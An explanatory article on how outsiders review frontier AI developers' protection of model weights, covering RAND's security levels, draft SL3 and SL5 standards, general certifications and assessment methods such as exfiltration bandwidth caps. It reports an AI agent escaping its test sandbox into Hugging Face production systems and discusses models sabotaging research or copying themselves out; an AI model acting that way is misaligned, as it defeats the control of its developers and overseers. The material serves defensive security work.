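# Invited external security reviews of frontier AI developers: how outsiders check the protection of model weights and infrastructure

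## What is an invited security review of an AI developer?

In an invited security review, outsiders examine how well an AI company protects its models against theft and unauthorised access. The review is voluntary, and the company may act on the findings, ignore them or keep them to itself. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the current limit of capability (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example). The most important asset they have to protect is the model weights.

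### What a thief would take

A model starts as a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the model performs well, and the finished numbers, called weights, represent what the model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts their size for frontier models in the range of terabytes.

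The weight files contain the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models of an earlier generation. RAND estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training bill and pays only for running the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

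Unauthorised copying of this kind is called exfiltration. The original stays where it was, so the owner may notice nothing. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. The size of the files helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot than a short document.

A developer cannot get a model's weights back once a copy has leaked. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A leak probably has much the same effects as the release of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that nobody can recall such weights and that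 the original developer can no longer monitor or restrict their use. Adapting a finished model also takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that further training or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

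Someone who steals a model's weights is in the same position as those downloaders, except that the developer never judged the model fit for release. While a developer controls the weights, it can act against misuse. CBS News reports that when Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't ban a thief who runs Claude on private hardware, because the thief wouldn't need an account.

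### Where copies sit and what guards them

A developer rarely has only one copy. RAND's report distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection:

- the cluster of machines that trains it;
- the research environment, where staff study and adjust the trained model;
- deployment inside the company;
- deployment to the public through an online interface, on what engineers call inference servers (inference is the running of a trained model);
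- installations at another organisation, which runs the model on its own premises.

Training also leaves checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of the weights at a given stage, and companies keep backups. Some of the machines may belong to a cloud partner whose buildings and staff the developer does not control. RAND observes that one less secure copy is enough for a theft, even where security is otherwise comprehensive. A reviewer therefore needs an inventory of copies before doing much else. RAND advised developers to gather the copies on a limited number of systems with controlled and monitored access. When it announced the report, RAND (2024) said that neither this measure nor its other priorities were widely used, though all of them were feasible within a year.

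A reviewer can check three areas: the physical security of the sites, the cyber security of the systems, and the rules on which people and programs may access the weights. Each area consists of controls, which are individual protective measures that an outsider can verify are in place and working. A typical control, from a RAND list for AI systems, is "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices".

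At the sites, reviewers look at guards, locks, visitor records and searches for unauthorised equipment. Such equipment can be as simple as a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Data centres that run finished models need these checks as much as those that train them, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running models.

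Cyber security covers networks, software updates, encryption, passwords and the suppliers of all of these. Breaches often begin far from the data that attackers want. RAND describes the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which started with a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program had a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Attackers reached customer data at the American retailer Target through the company that maintained its heating and ventilation.

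Access rules set out who may access the weights, for what purpose and with whose approval. They exist largely because of insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage, either willingly or under coercion. An outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee, or get a confederate hired. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A restricted interface that lets staff use the model but not copy it resolves part of this conflict.

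Access rules need to cover programs as well as people, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have made this more pressing. Shivam reports that in July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it during a test and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the reports do not describe a theft of OpenAI's own weights, a reviewer who asks only which employees can read the weights now overlooks agents, which can also get around barriers.

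Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and notes that many of them are independent ways to reach the same files. Know-how is mostly outside the scope of these reviews. A model's design is harder to guard than terabytes of model weights because an engineer can memorize it.

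### What makes a review "invited"

Three features define an invited review: the developer consents to it, the developer helps to set its scope, and the findings do not bind.

Because a review requires the developer's consent, the developer can decline it, or admit one reviewer and refuse another. A recent example involves tests of what models can do, which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has typically carried out before new models are released. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the institute, though it had given similar American bodies access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model at its release.

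A review's scope is the set of systems, sites, models, threats and dates it covers. Developers have good reasons to want a say in it, since they know their own systems best and have secrets to keep. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. No settled protocol limits that influence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks developing protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the tasks facing the field. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments, as the paper discloses, but the ranking came from more than 20 experts in industry, government and civil society.

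A finding is a weakness, or a departure from the chosen standard, that the reviewers record, usually with a recommended repair. Findings do not legally bind the developer, though it may have bound itself in other ways, for instance by a contract with a large customer. RAND's scale of five security levels, which runs from resisting amateurs to resisting the most capable states, includes "mandatory external reviews" from the second level up. But RAND offers the scale as guidance and says it is not a compliance regime, so these reviews are mandatory only for a company that wants to reach the level.

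The table sets the typical invited review beside four other kinds of scrutiny.

| Kind of scrutiny | Who starts it | Who sets the criteria | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited security review | The developer, or an outsider whose offer it accepts | Developer and reviewers, by agreement | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell | Nothing in law; the developer decides on repairs |
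| Audit | The organisation, or a law or contract that demands one | A published standard, a regulation, or the organisation's own claims | Management and board; outsiders often get a summary | An adverse conclusion, with whatever effect law or contract gives it |
| Certification | The organisation applies, often because customers ask | The body that issues the standard | The certifier sees the evidence; the public sees the certificate | No certificate, or the loss of one |
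| Government inspection | A public authority | Legislators and regulators | The authority, and sometimes the public | Orders, fines or loss of a licence, where the law provides for them |
| Evaluation of a model's capabilities | The developer, a government institute or independent researchers | The evaluators, often with the developer's own risk thresholds | The developer; often the public, in part | New safeguards or a delayed release, usually at the developer's discretion |

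Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process by which a qualified party gives assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. An invited review that fits this definition is a voluntary audit. Many invited reviews will be looser, with reviewers looking for weaknesses and listing repairs without giving a verdict. Invited reviews differ more clearly from inspections because they lack enforcement. RAND has studied regimes that do enforce security standards, in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors.

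A security review of an AI developer assesses how hard it would be to steal its models, whereas a capability evaluation measures how much harm a model could help someone do. The two are connected because developers' own safety policies usually require stronger protection for more capable models, but the result of one can't be inferred from the other. Company announcements about outside assessments can blur this distinction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, after signing a White House accord on AI in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. These are invited assessments, but they cover whether the models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. None of the four organisations is tasked with checking whether an intruder could steal the weights.

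Security reviews share some purposes with other third-party assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the developers' industry body, lists three: outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods to see whether the conclusions hold, or supply expertise the company lacks. In a security review, this might mean checking the company's encryption records, attempting a break-in, or lending the company a specialist in state espionage.

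### One review from start to finish

Suppose that a developer, some months before releasing a new model, asks a security firm to examine how it protects the weights. The two sides first agree on the scope. The developer offers its training cluster and inference servers, and the reviewers ask for the backups too and get them. A cloud partner refuses to open one of its buildings, so that site is excluded. Next they choose a standard, which determines what counts as a weakness. The developer then decides whom to let in and on what terms, because a reviewer with a login is one more route to the weights (RAND warns that attackers can exploit the privileged access of third-party auditors, as they can that of employees). For six weeks the reviewers read configuration files and access logs, interview engineers and try to reach the weights as an intruder would. They find an old checkpoint that forty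 people can open on a research server, and a dozen smaller faults elsewhere. The developer reads the draft report, corrects two factual errors and disputes the severity of one finding. It deletes the old checkpoint, repairs most of the faults and postpones one expensive change to its network. It then publishes a one-page summary that names the firm but omits the closed building and the postponed change. If the developer asks, the reviewers return half a year later to check the repairs.

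### Reach and credibility

Nobody in this imaginary story acts in bad faith, yet a customer or government that reads the one-page summary learns little. Voluntary review raises two separate problems, and the first is which firms take part at all. An attacker who wants a capable model can pick the developer with the weakest protection, which may well be one that never invited a review. Brundage and colleagues add that selective participation can put responsible developers at a disadvantage, since they bear the burden of scrutiny while the public stays exposed to the weakest firms. People disagree about whether customers, insurers and rivals give developers enough reason to take part.

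The other difficulty is whether outsiders should believe a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, and an outside review is an improvement on that. But the company has helped to choose the reviewer, the scope and the published wording, and its systems keep changing after the reviewers leave. Brundage and colleagues say a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can become misleading within days or weeks. There may also be a trade-off between how credible reviews are and how many developers accept them, since a developer that would welcome a lenient review can refuse a rigorous one.

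## What standards can a developer's security be measured against?

How well model weights are protected depends on the attacker, since defences that stop a hobbyist may barely slow a foreign intelligence service. Developers and reviewers can measure security against standards written for model weights, which go back to RAND's 2024 report, or against general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, which ordinary software companies also use. The weight standards specify which attacker the defences should stop, while the general standards mostly leave that choice to the company.

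### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND (2024) sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", each with all the abilities of the one below it. OC1 covers amateurs and people who use the same attack indiscriminately against many targets, and OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority. Because the classes describe operations and not organisations, the same intelligence agency can run both OC5 operations and OC4 ones, which are the routine work that leading agencies can carry out more than a hundred times a year.

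The nine categories of attack method are running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, exploiting flaws in the access control system, bypassing that system, mounting attacks specific to AI, gaining access to isolated data or networks, physically intruding, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. RAND put a method on its list of 38 if it found a real case of the method being used, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

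Experts then gave each method 1 to 5 points for how feasible they estimated it was for each class of attacker, producing 190 scores. Each score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation using that method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to obtain them. The scores also account for willingness, so a method scores lower if an agency could use it but would rather not risk exposing it.

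The five security levels correspond to the five classes of attacker. RAND first assigned each measure that blocks a certain method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Experts then adjusted the lists, partly to add independent layers of defence in case one fails. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of what the level adds | Independent layers required |
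|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; a log of who opened the weights | None stated |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only; review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation | None stated |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying; regular sweeps for unauthorised devices | 2 |
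| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3 upward, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A favourable SL2 review is therefore no evidence of what a disgruntled engineer could do.

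The phrase "at SL3" is also somewhat ambiguous. It can mean that a system would probably stop an SL3 attacker, which is how RAND defines the level, or that the company has put the measures on the SL3 list in place. A company can implement the listed measures and still be open to theft. One option on the list lets researchers run any code they like on the weights if the machine's total output stays low, for example below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The report mentions a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, which for a one-terabyte model lets out about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or 0.35 percent. But a thief may not need the whole file, since compressed weights still perform decently and part of a model may be enough. The report therefore advises developers to treat a model as at least ten times smaller than it is. By that measure the same cap lets out 3.5 percent a year, so a reviewer needs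 to ask which size the company used.

### Where the estimates come from

The scores are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, according to its chapter on method (the conclusion counts 31). Six came from national security agencies, six from the security industry and fourteen from frontier AI companies. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half had worked for the kind of company that the levels measure. They probably know the systems better than anyone else, and they know what the stricter levels would cost.

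Most of these experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND showed them draft scores, brought them together in workshops and used a rough centre of opinion rather than calculating an average. It set aside claims that documented attacks contradicted. Nobody measured success rates, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure them for the top classes. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

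RAND thinks the scores may understate the threat for this reason, and because people tend to judge an attack by its full cost. If a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, an attack that depends on it looks expensive, but a state that already has the flaw can reuse it for very little. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially.

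The experts agreed less about how to stop more capable attackers. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals above that. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against all attackers, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A reviewer who finds that a company falls short of SL2 can therefore cite a near consensus, whereas a verdict on SL4 or SL5 depends a good deal on which experts one believes.

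### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, provides a more exact standard for SL3. It proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Entries in the catalogue state requirements in general terms and often leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often it must do something or which systems the rule applies to. An "overlay" is a document that fills in such blanks and adds guidance for a particular use.

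The 262 controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. That is close to the 30 implied by the 2024 scores, which rated eight of the original 38 methods as feasible for the state-level classes but not for OC1 to OC3. The new framework seems to keep the earlier logic of choosing measures that block what the attacker can realistically do.

Numbered controls should make reviews easier to compare, because firms examining different developers can report on the same items and cite the control that failed in each finding. Reviewers can also use NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, which gives procedures for assessing the controls in the catalogue, although controls that RAND has changed may need modified tests.

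RAND designed the controls so that a developer can introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. Less than six months have passed since publication, so this timetable is still an estimate. A list this long also carries a risk because, as RAND noted in 2024, a very prescriptive framework can draw an organisation's attention away from its own needs and towards the predefined requirements. A developer could meet all 262 controls even if none of them addressed its worst weakness.

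### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which addresses the highest security level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and the vetting of staff, so a reviewer couldn't yet use it as a complete standard.

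The adversary in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, at which point rival states would have strong reasons to steal its models or sabotage its work. The draft therefore covers research software, the data that goes into models (which an attacker could poison) and model outputs (which could help someone imitate the models), as well as the weights.

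The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", separate areas for the machines that work directly on the weights. Each enclave is at a single site and runs only code that has been tested and cryptographically signed, so researchers can't write and run code there interactively. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's edge should keep the weights from leaving even if every other defence has failed. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the design may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, which developers might want to do.

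The buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US directive on facilities for handling especially sensitive intelligence. The rooms that hold the network need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and normally have no windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are forbidden. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, which a spy can use to reconstruct data.

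Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and people in the two highest levels also go through interviews. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against this adversary.

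#### Who wrote it, and who signs off

Many of the people who would have to meet the standard helped to develop it. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and former security leaders from Google, Google DeepMind and the US National Security Agency, though it notes that being named doesn't imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* counts over 50 participants, including data centre operators and chip providers, while the draft mentions a technical group of 100. The draft also acknowledges two people from the review firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and people who run these systems know what can work in practice. But developers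 and at least one review firm have helped to write standards that they may later apply.

A government authority has to accredit any room the US government builds to ICD 705. The SL5 draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, so a developer could declare a facility fit for SL5 without an outsider having seen it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Invited reviewers could offer a second opinion, but it would have no formal role in the accreditation. They would also depend on the company's custodians to get in, because anyone without SenL-5 clearance must be escorted at all times and have everything they do logged.

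Some other open questions are technical. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. They have yet to set the bandwidth limit for the enclaves. The chips are also a problem. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for instance, protecting the accelerator's memory depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the draft gives little reason to think this has changed.

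### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP certify

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, so a developer may well have both before it considers RAND's levels. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The company itself describes the system that the accountant examines.

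ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A certificate confirms that the organisation assesses its risks, selects controls, and checks and improves the results. The certificate applies to a stated scope, and the organisation can omit controls from the standard's reference list if it justifies doing so.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Its traditional baselines are sets of controls from NIST SP 800-53, with stricter sets for services where a breach could do more harm. An approval covers the service within a defined boundary, which needn't include the supplier's other work.

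A developer could get a clean report that provides little information about the security of its weights. Suppose it commissions a SOC 2 Type II report on the business version of its chatbot. The accountant examines customer accounts, support tools and the handling of customers' data, and finds no problems. The company's description of the system leaves out the training cluster and the research servers, which also hold copies of the weights. The report is accurate, but a forgotten checkpoint on a research server would not affect its findings.

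Widening the scope would only partly help, because none of these standards specifies an attacker that the defences must stop. RAND observed in 2024 that general security frameworks have moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This lets companies fit security to their needs, but they can reach very different conclusions about what is adequate. The SL4 benchmark, from the other family of standards, includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest traditional baseline, as a single line among dozens of further measures.

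The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has tried to adapt this kind of auditing to AI. According to its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should obtain the developer's SOC 2 or ISO reports, where these exist, and confirm that the audits covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. They should also check whether the developer fixed the problems found earlier and whether independent auditors verified the fixes.

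The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that weights and checkpoints carry a digital signature and that the company validates them before deployment. A signature shows whether someone has altered a file, but it doesn't prevent theft, since a stolen copy still works. Other entries in the guidelines concern theft, such as one on protecting the interfaces through which customers use a model, but the guidelines contain no equivalent of a security level.

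Security standards may not guarantee an outside review. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* requires assessors to be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system, which might still allow assessors from another department of the same company.

NIST is developing its own overlays for AI. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) was still an outline in January. It covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI and assumes they already meet the catalogue's moderate baseline. A frontier developer worried about state-backed thieves would need considerably more protection than this.

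### Two-person approval under different standards

These standards differ most clearly on whether they require that no one person can access the weights alone. RAND's list of controls for AI systems in general tells developers to encrypt the weights and restrict access by role and privilege, which still allows one authorised employee to access them alone.

NIST SP 800-53 includes a control called "dual authorization", which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. It requires two authorised people to approve certain privileged commands or other actions. The organisation chooses which ones, so a company could apply the control to deleting backups but not to actions involving the model weights, and an assessor could still find the control in place. NIST adds that organisations should consider rotating these duties among staff, which makes it harder for two people to conspire.

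RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. The company must also block ways around this rule, such as a command that forces a change through. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. Researchers don't need a second person's approval for everyday tasks, because their interfaces are meant to prevent them from copying the weights.

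The SL5 draft requires one of the two people to be a SenL-5 custodian whenever an operation involves the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want technology to enforce this, using either software that waits for both approvals or "split knowledge", in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key and neither can use it alone. The rule also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that hold the network.

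A reviewer needs different evidence in each case. For the general entry, reading the company's policy and sampling some approvals may be enough. An SL3 reviewer would also have to look for bypasses, and an SL5 reviewer would need to know how the company divides its keys and who has been in the room. Even at SL5, the company still defines which operations require two people, and no version of the rule stops two custodians from agreeing to steal the weights together.

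### What the standards leave open

Neither of the new documents on weights covers SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading states. For that level, reviewers have to use the 2024 benchmark, which relies heavily on confidential computing, a technique that protects data even while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technique promising but not ready for production. The experts also disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow researchers down, so those parts of the benchmark are the least settled.

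RAND also describes only the protection each level probably requires, leaving others to decide which level a given model needs. Of two developers with equally capable models, one could aim for SL2 and the other for SL4, and each could receive a favourable review against its own target.

The standards are also only starting to address AI models as a threat to their own developers. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider. Many defences against state attackers would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it.

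*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. This knowledge is worth stealing because, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. The framework describes 44 attack methods and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which build on RAND's levels for protecting model weights.

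Know-how exists in engineers' memories as well as in code, documents and chat messages. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence gathering and other non-digital threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, since a researcher can give away an important idea in casual conversation or at a conference. The main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know all of it. At ISL1 and ISL2 this requires little beyond ordinary good practice, but at the top levels it can involve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which many would presumably resent.

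Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would require but do not say which level a company should choose. They think a developer could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, so reviewers who report a single level need to specify whether it applies to the weights or the know-how.

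## How does a reviewer test whether the protection works?

After the developer and the reviewers choose a standard, the reviewers have to check whether the controls exist and would stop a thief. NIST publishes a detailed method for this in SP 800-53A, the companion to its catalogue of controls. NIST (2022) issued the current edition in January 2022 and updated it in November 2023. It replaced the 2014 edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, which covers the planning of a review at length.

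NIST wrote the method for US federal agencies but encouraged private companies to consider it. In an agency, a senior official reads the assessment and decides whether the system may start or keep operating. An invited review usually has no such official, so a developer can adopt the whole method without deciding what happens after a bad result. NIST describes assessment as a way to gather information that doesn't itself produce security.

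### Agreeing on the threat and the scope

The reviewers first need to know which attacker the protection should stop, and in particular whether the threat includes insiders.

*800-53a*, a set of unofficial notes on the current edition, lists what the scope of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) should define at a minimum:

- the sites, users and groups involved;
- the systems that the testers may attack;
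- the kinds of attacker they imitate;
- the goal of the simulated attack;
- the time and resources available;
- the rules of engagement.

A review of model weight security needs most of these definitions even if nobody attempts a break-in. For example, the goal might be to reach one complete checkpoint, and the rules might forbid testers from copying a real one.

The reviewers then write a plan for the organisation's officials to approve. Under the 2014 edition, these officials check that the plan is complete, fits the organisation's security objectives and is worth its cost. In an invited review, the developer could use this step to remove awkward items. The reviewers can at least record what they asked for and what the developer refused.

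Developers can reasonably refuse some tests. NIST warns that a test can take a critical component offline or make it fail, and a developer will not want to risk that on its cluster during an expensive training run. The reviewers could test a replica instead, but they would need evidence that the replica has the same settings as the cluster.

A developer may also offer the results of earlier reviews to save time. NIST asks assessors to consider what has changed since, how long ago those reviews took place and how independent the earlier assessors were. A company's self-assessment can't replace evidence in a review that requires more independence.

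### Listing every copy and every route

NIST suggests starting with the controls that produce a general description of the system, such as the inventory of components and the record of standard settings, because they help assessors understand everything else. For model weights, the equivalent is the list of their copies.

The developer can supply a first list of copies of the weights, but the copies it has forgotten are likely to be the worst protected, so reviewers also need sources that don't depend on anyone's memory. They can search storage systems for files of the right size and format, and read the training logs to see how many checkpoints the software saved. Bills from cloud providers may reveal storage that nobody mentioned. If the logs record 400 checkpoints and the list contains 12, the developer has to account for the other 388.

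For each copy of the weights, the reviewers list the ways of reaching it, starting with the people who have permission to open the file. Administrators may be able to grant that permission to anyone, including themselves. Programs and AI agents can have access through their own accounts. Someone with the encryption keys can unlock a backup, someone who can change the software that loads the weights can make it send them elsewhere, and a technician can remove a disk. So even if only eight people are on the permission list, many more may be able to get the weights with one extra step.

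### Examining, interviewing and testing

SP 800-53A gives assessors three ways to obtain evidence. They can examine documents, settings, records or equipment, interview the people responsible for them, or test a control by operating it under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) applies the same three methods to companies that handle sensitive government data.

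Ross and Pillitteri break each requirement into statements that an assessor can judge as met or unmet. For example, for privileged accounts, which give administrators unusual powers over a system, the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may have one, whether only those people do, and whether they use an ordinary account for work unrelated to security. The evidence can include the access policy, a system-generated list of privileged accounts, the list of administrators, and the logs. The assessor can also interview administrators and test the mechanism that limits their powers.

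Suppose a developer's policy allows 12 people to administer the servers that hold its weights, but the system lists 15 privileged accounts. In interviews, the reviewers learn that two of the extra accounts belong to automated programs and the third belongs to an engineer who changed teams in spring. They ask the engineer to log in while they watch, and the login works. The reviewers had to combine these steps to find that someone who no longer needed the weights could still administer the servers.

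Interviews can also reveal exceptions to written procedures. A procedure may require two approvals for an urgent repair, but the engineer on duty at night can explain what people do when the second approver is asleep. It helps to interview several people separately, because managers tend to describe the written rule and leave out the shortcuts that engineers mention.

For each method, the reviewers choose a depth (how closely they look) and a coverage (how many items or people they include). NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a guide to worked examples for older editions, uses different verbs for different depths. An assessor who "reviews" a document looks for missing content and obvious errors, while one who "analyses" it looks for strong grounds to believe it is correct and complete. The guide also distinguishes reading someone else's description of a mechanism from looking at the mechanism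 directly. A screenshot of a firewall's settings, even a genuine one, counts as a description.

The deepest tests require extensive inside knowledge, such as source code and detailed designs, so the developer also has to work out how to give reviewers access safely. Assessors don't have to use every method on every item. According to *800-53a*, the quality of the results depends on how sound the reasons for choosing the methods were. This flexibility keeps reviews affordable, but because of it, two competent firms could examine the same control differently and reach conclusions that are hard to compare.

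The reviewers record a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied" for each statement. Ross and Pillitteri explain that "other than satisfied" can also mean the assessor couldn't get enough information. So if a cloud partner keeps the reviewers out of a building that is in scope, they can record it as "other than satisfied", but if the parties remove the building from the scope beforehand, the report contains no finding about it.

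### Illustration 1: a cap on outgoing data

A limit on how fast data can leave is one of the few protections for model weights whose effect a reviewer can calculate. Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte:

- The file has 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits.
- At 10 gigabits per second, a fast data-centre connection, it leaves in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.
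- At 1 megabit per second, it leaves in 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The cap makes the theft 10,000 times slower, which gives the developer 93 days to catch the thief before the full file is out. An intruder who went unnoticed for a year could send out almost 4 terabytes at the capped speed. If a copy compressed to a tenth of the size is good enough, the transfer takes just over nine days. The limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND mentioned in 2024 is over 1,000 times stricter, and under it the full file would take about 285 years to transfer.

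Before trusting such a cap, a reviewer must confirm several things:

- **Every exit is covered.** Ten separate connections with the same cap can together carry the file out in about nine days. Links for backups and remote maintenance count too.
- **Few people can raise it.** If the limit is physical, as in the SL5 draft, the reviewer needs to know who can reconfigure or replace the hardware, and whether anyone did so during the period.
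- **The size is realistic.** The calculation should use the smallest useful copy of the model.
- **Normal work fits under it.** Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected area, and call for other controls where this is untrue. If a token takes about four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, which may be too little for a popular public service.
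- **Someone adds up the traffic.** A thief can stay below any alarm that looks only at single hours or days, so the monitoring has to count what leaves over months.
- **The response is fast enough.** A cap buys time, and the developer needs to discover the transfer and stop it before that time runs out.
- **Physical removal is controlled.** A person can carry a terabyte out of the building on a single disk.
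- **It works in practice.** The reviewer should send a harmless file of known size through each exit and measure how long it takes.

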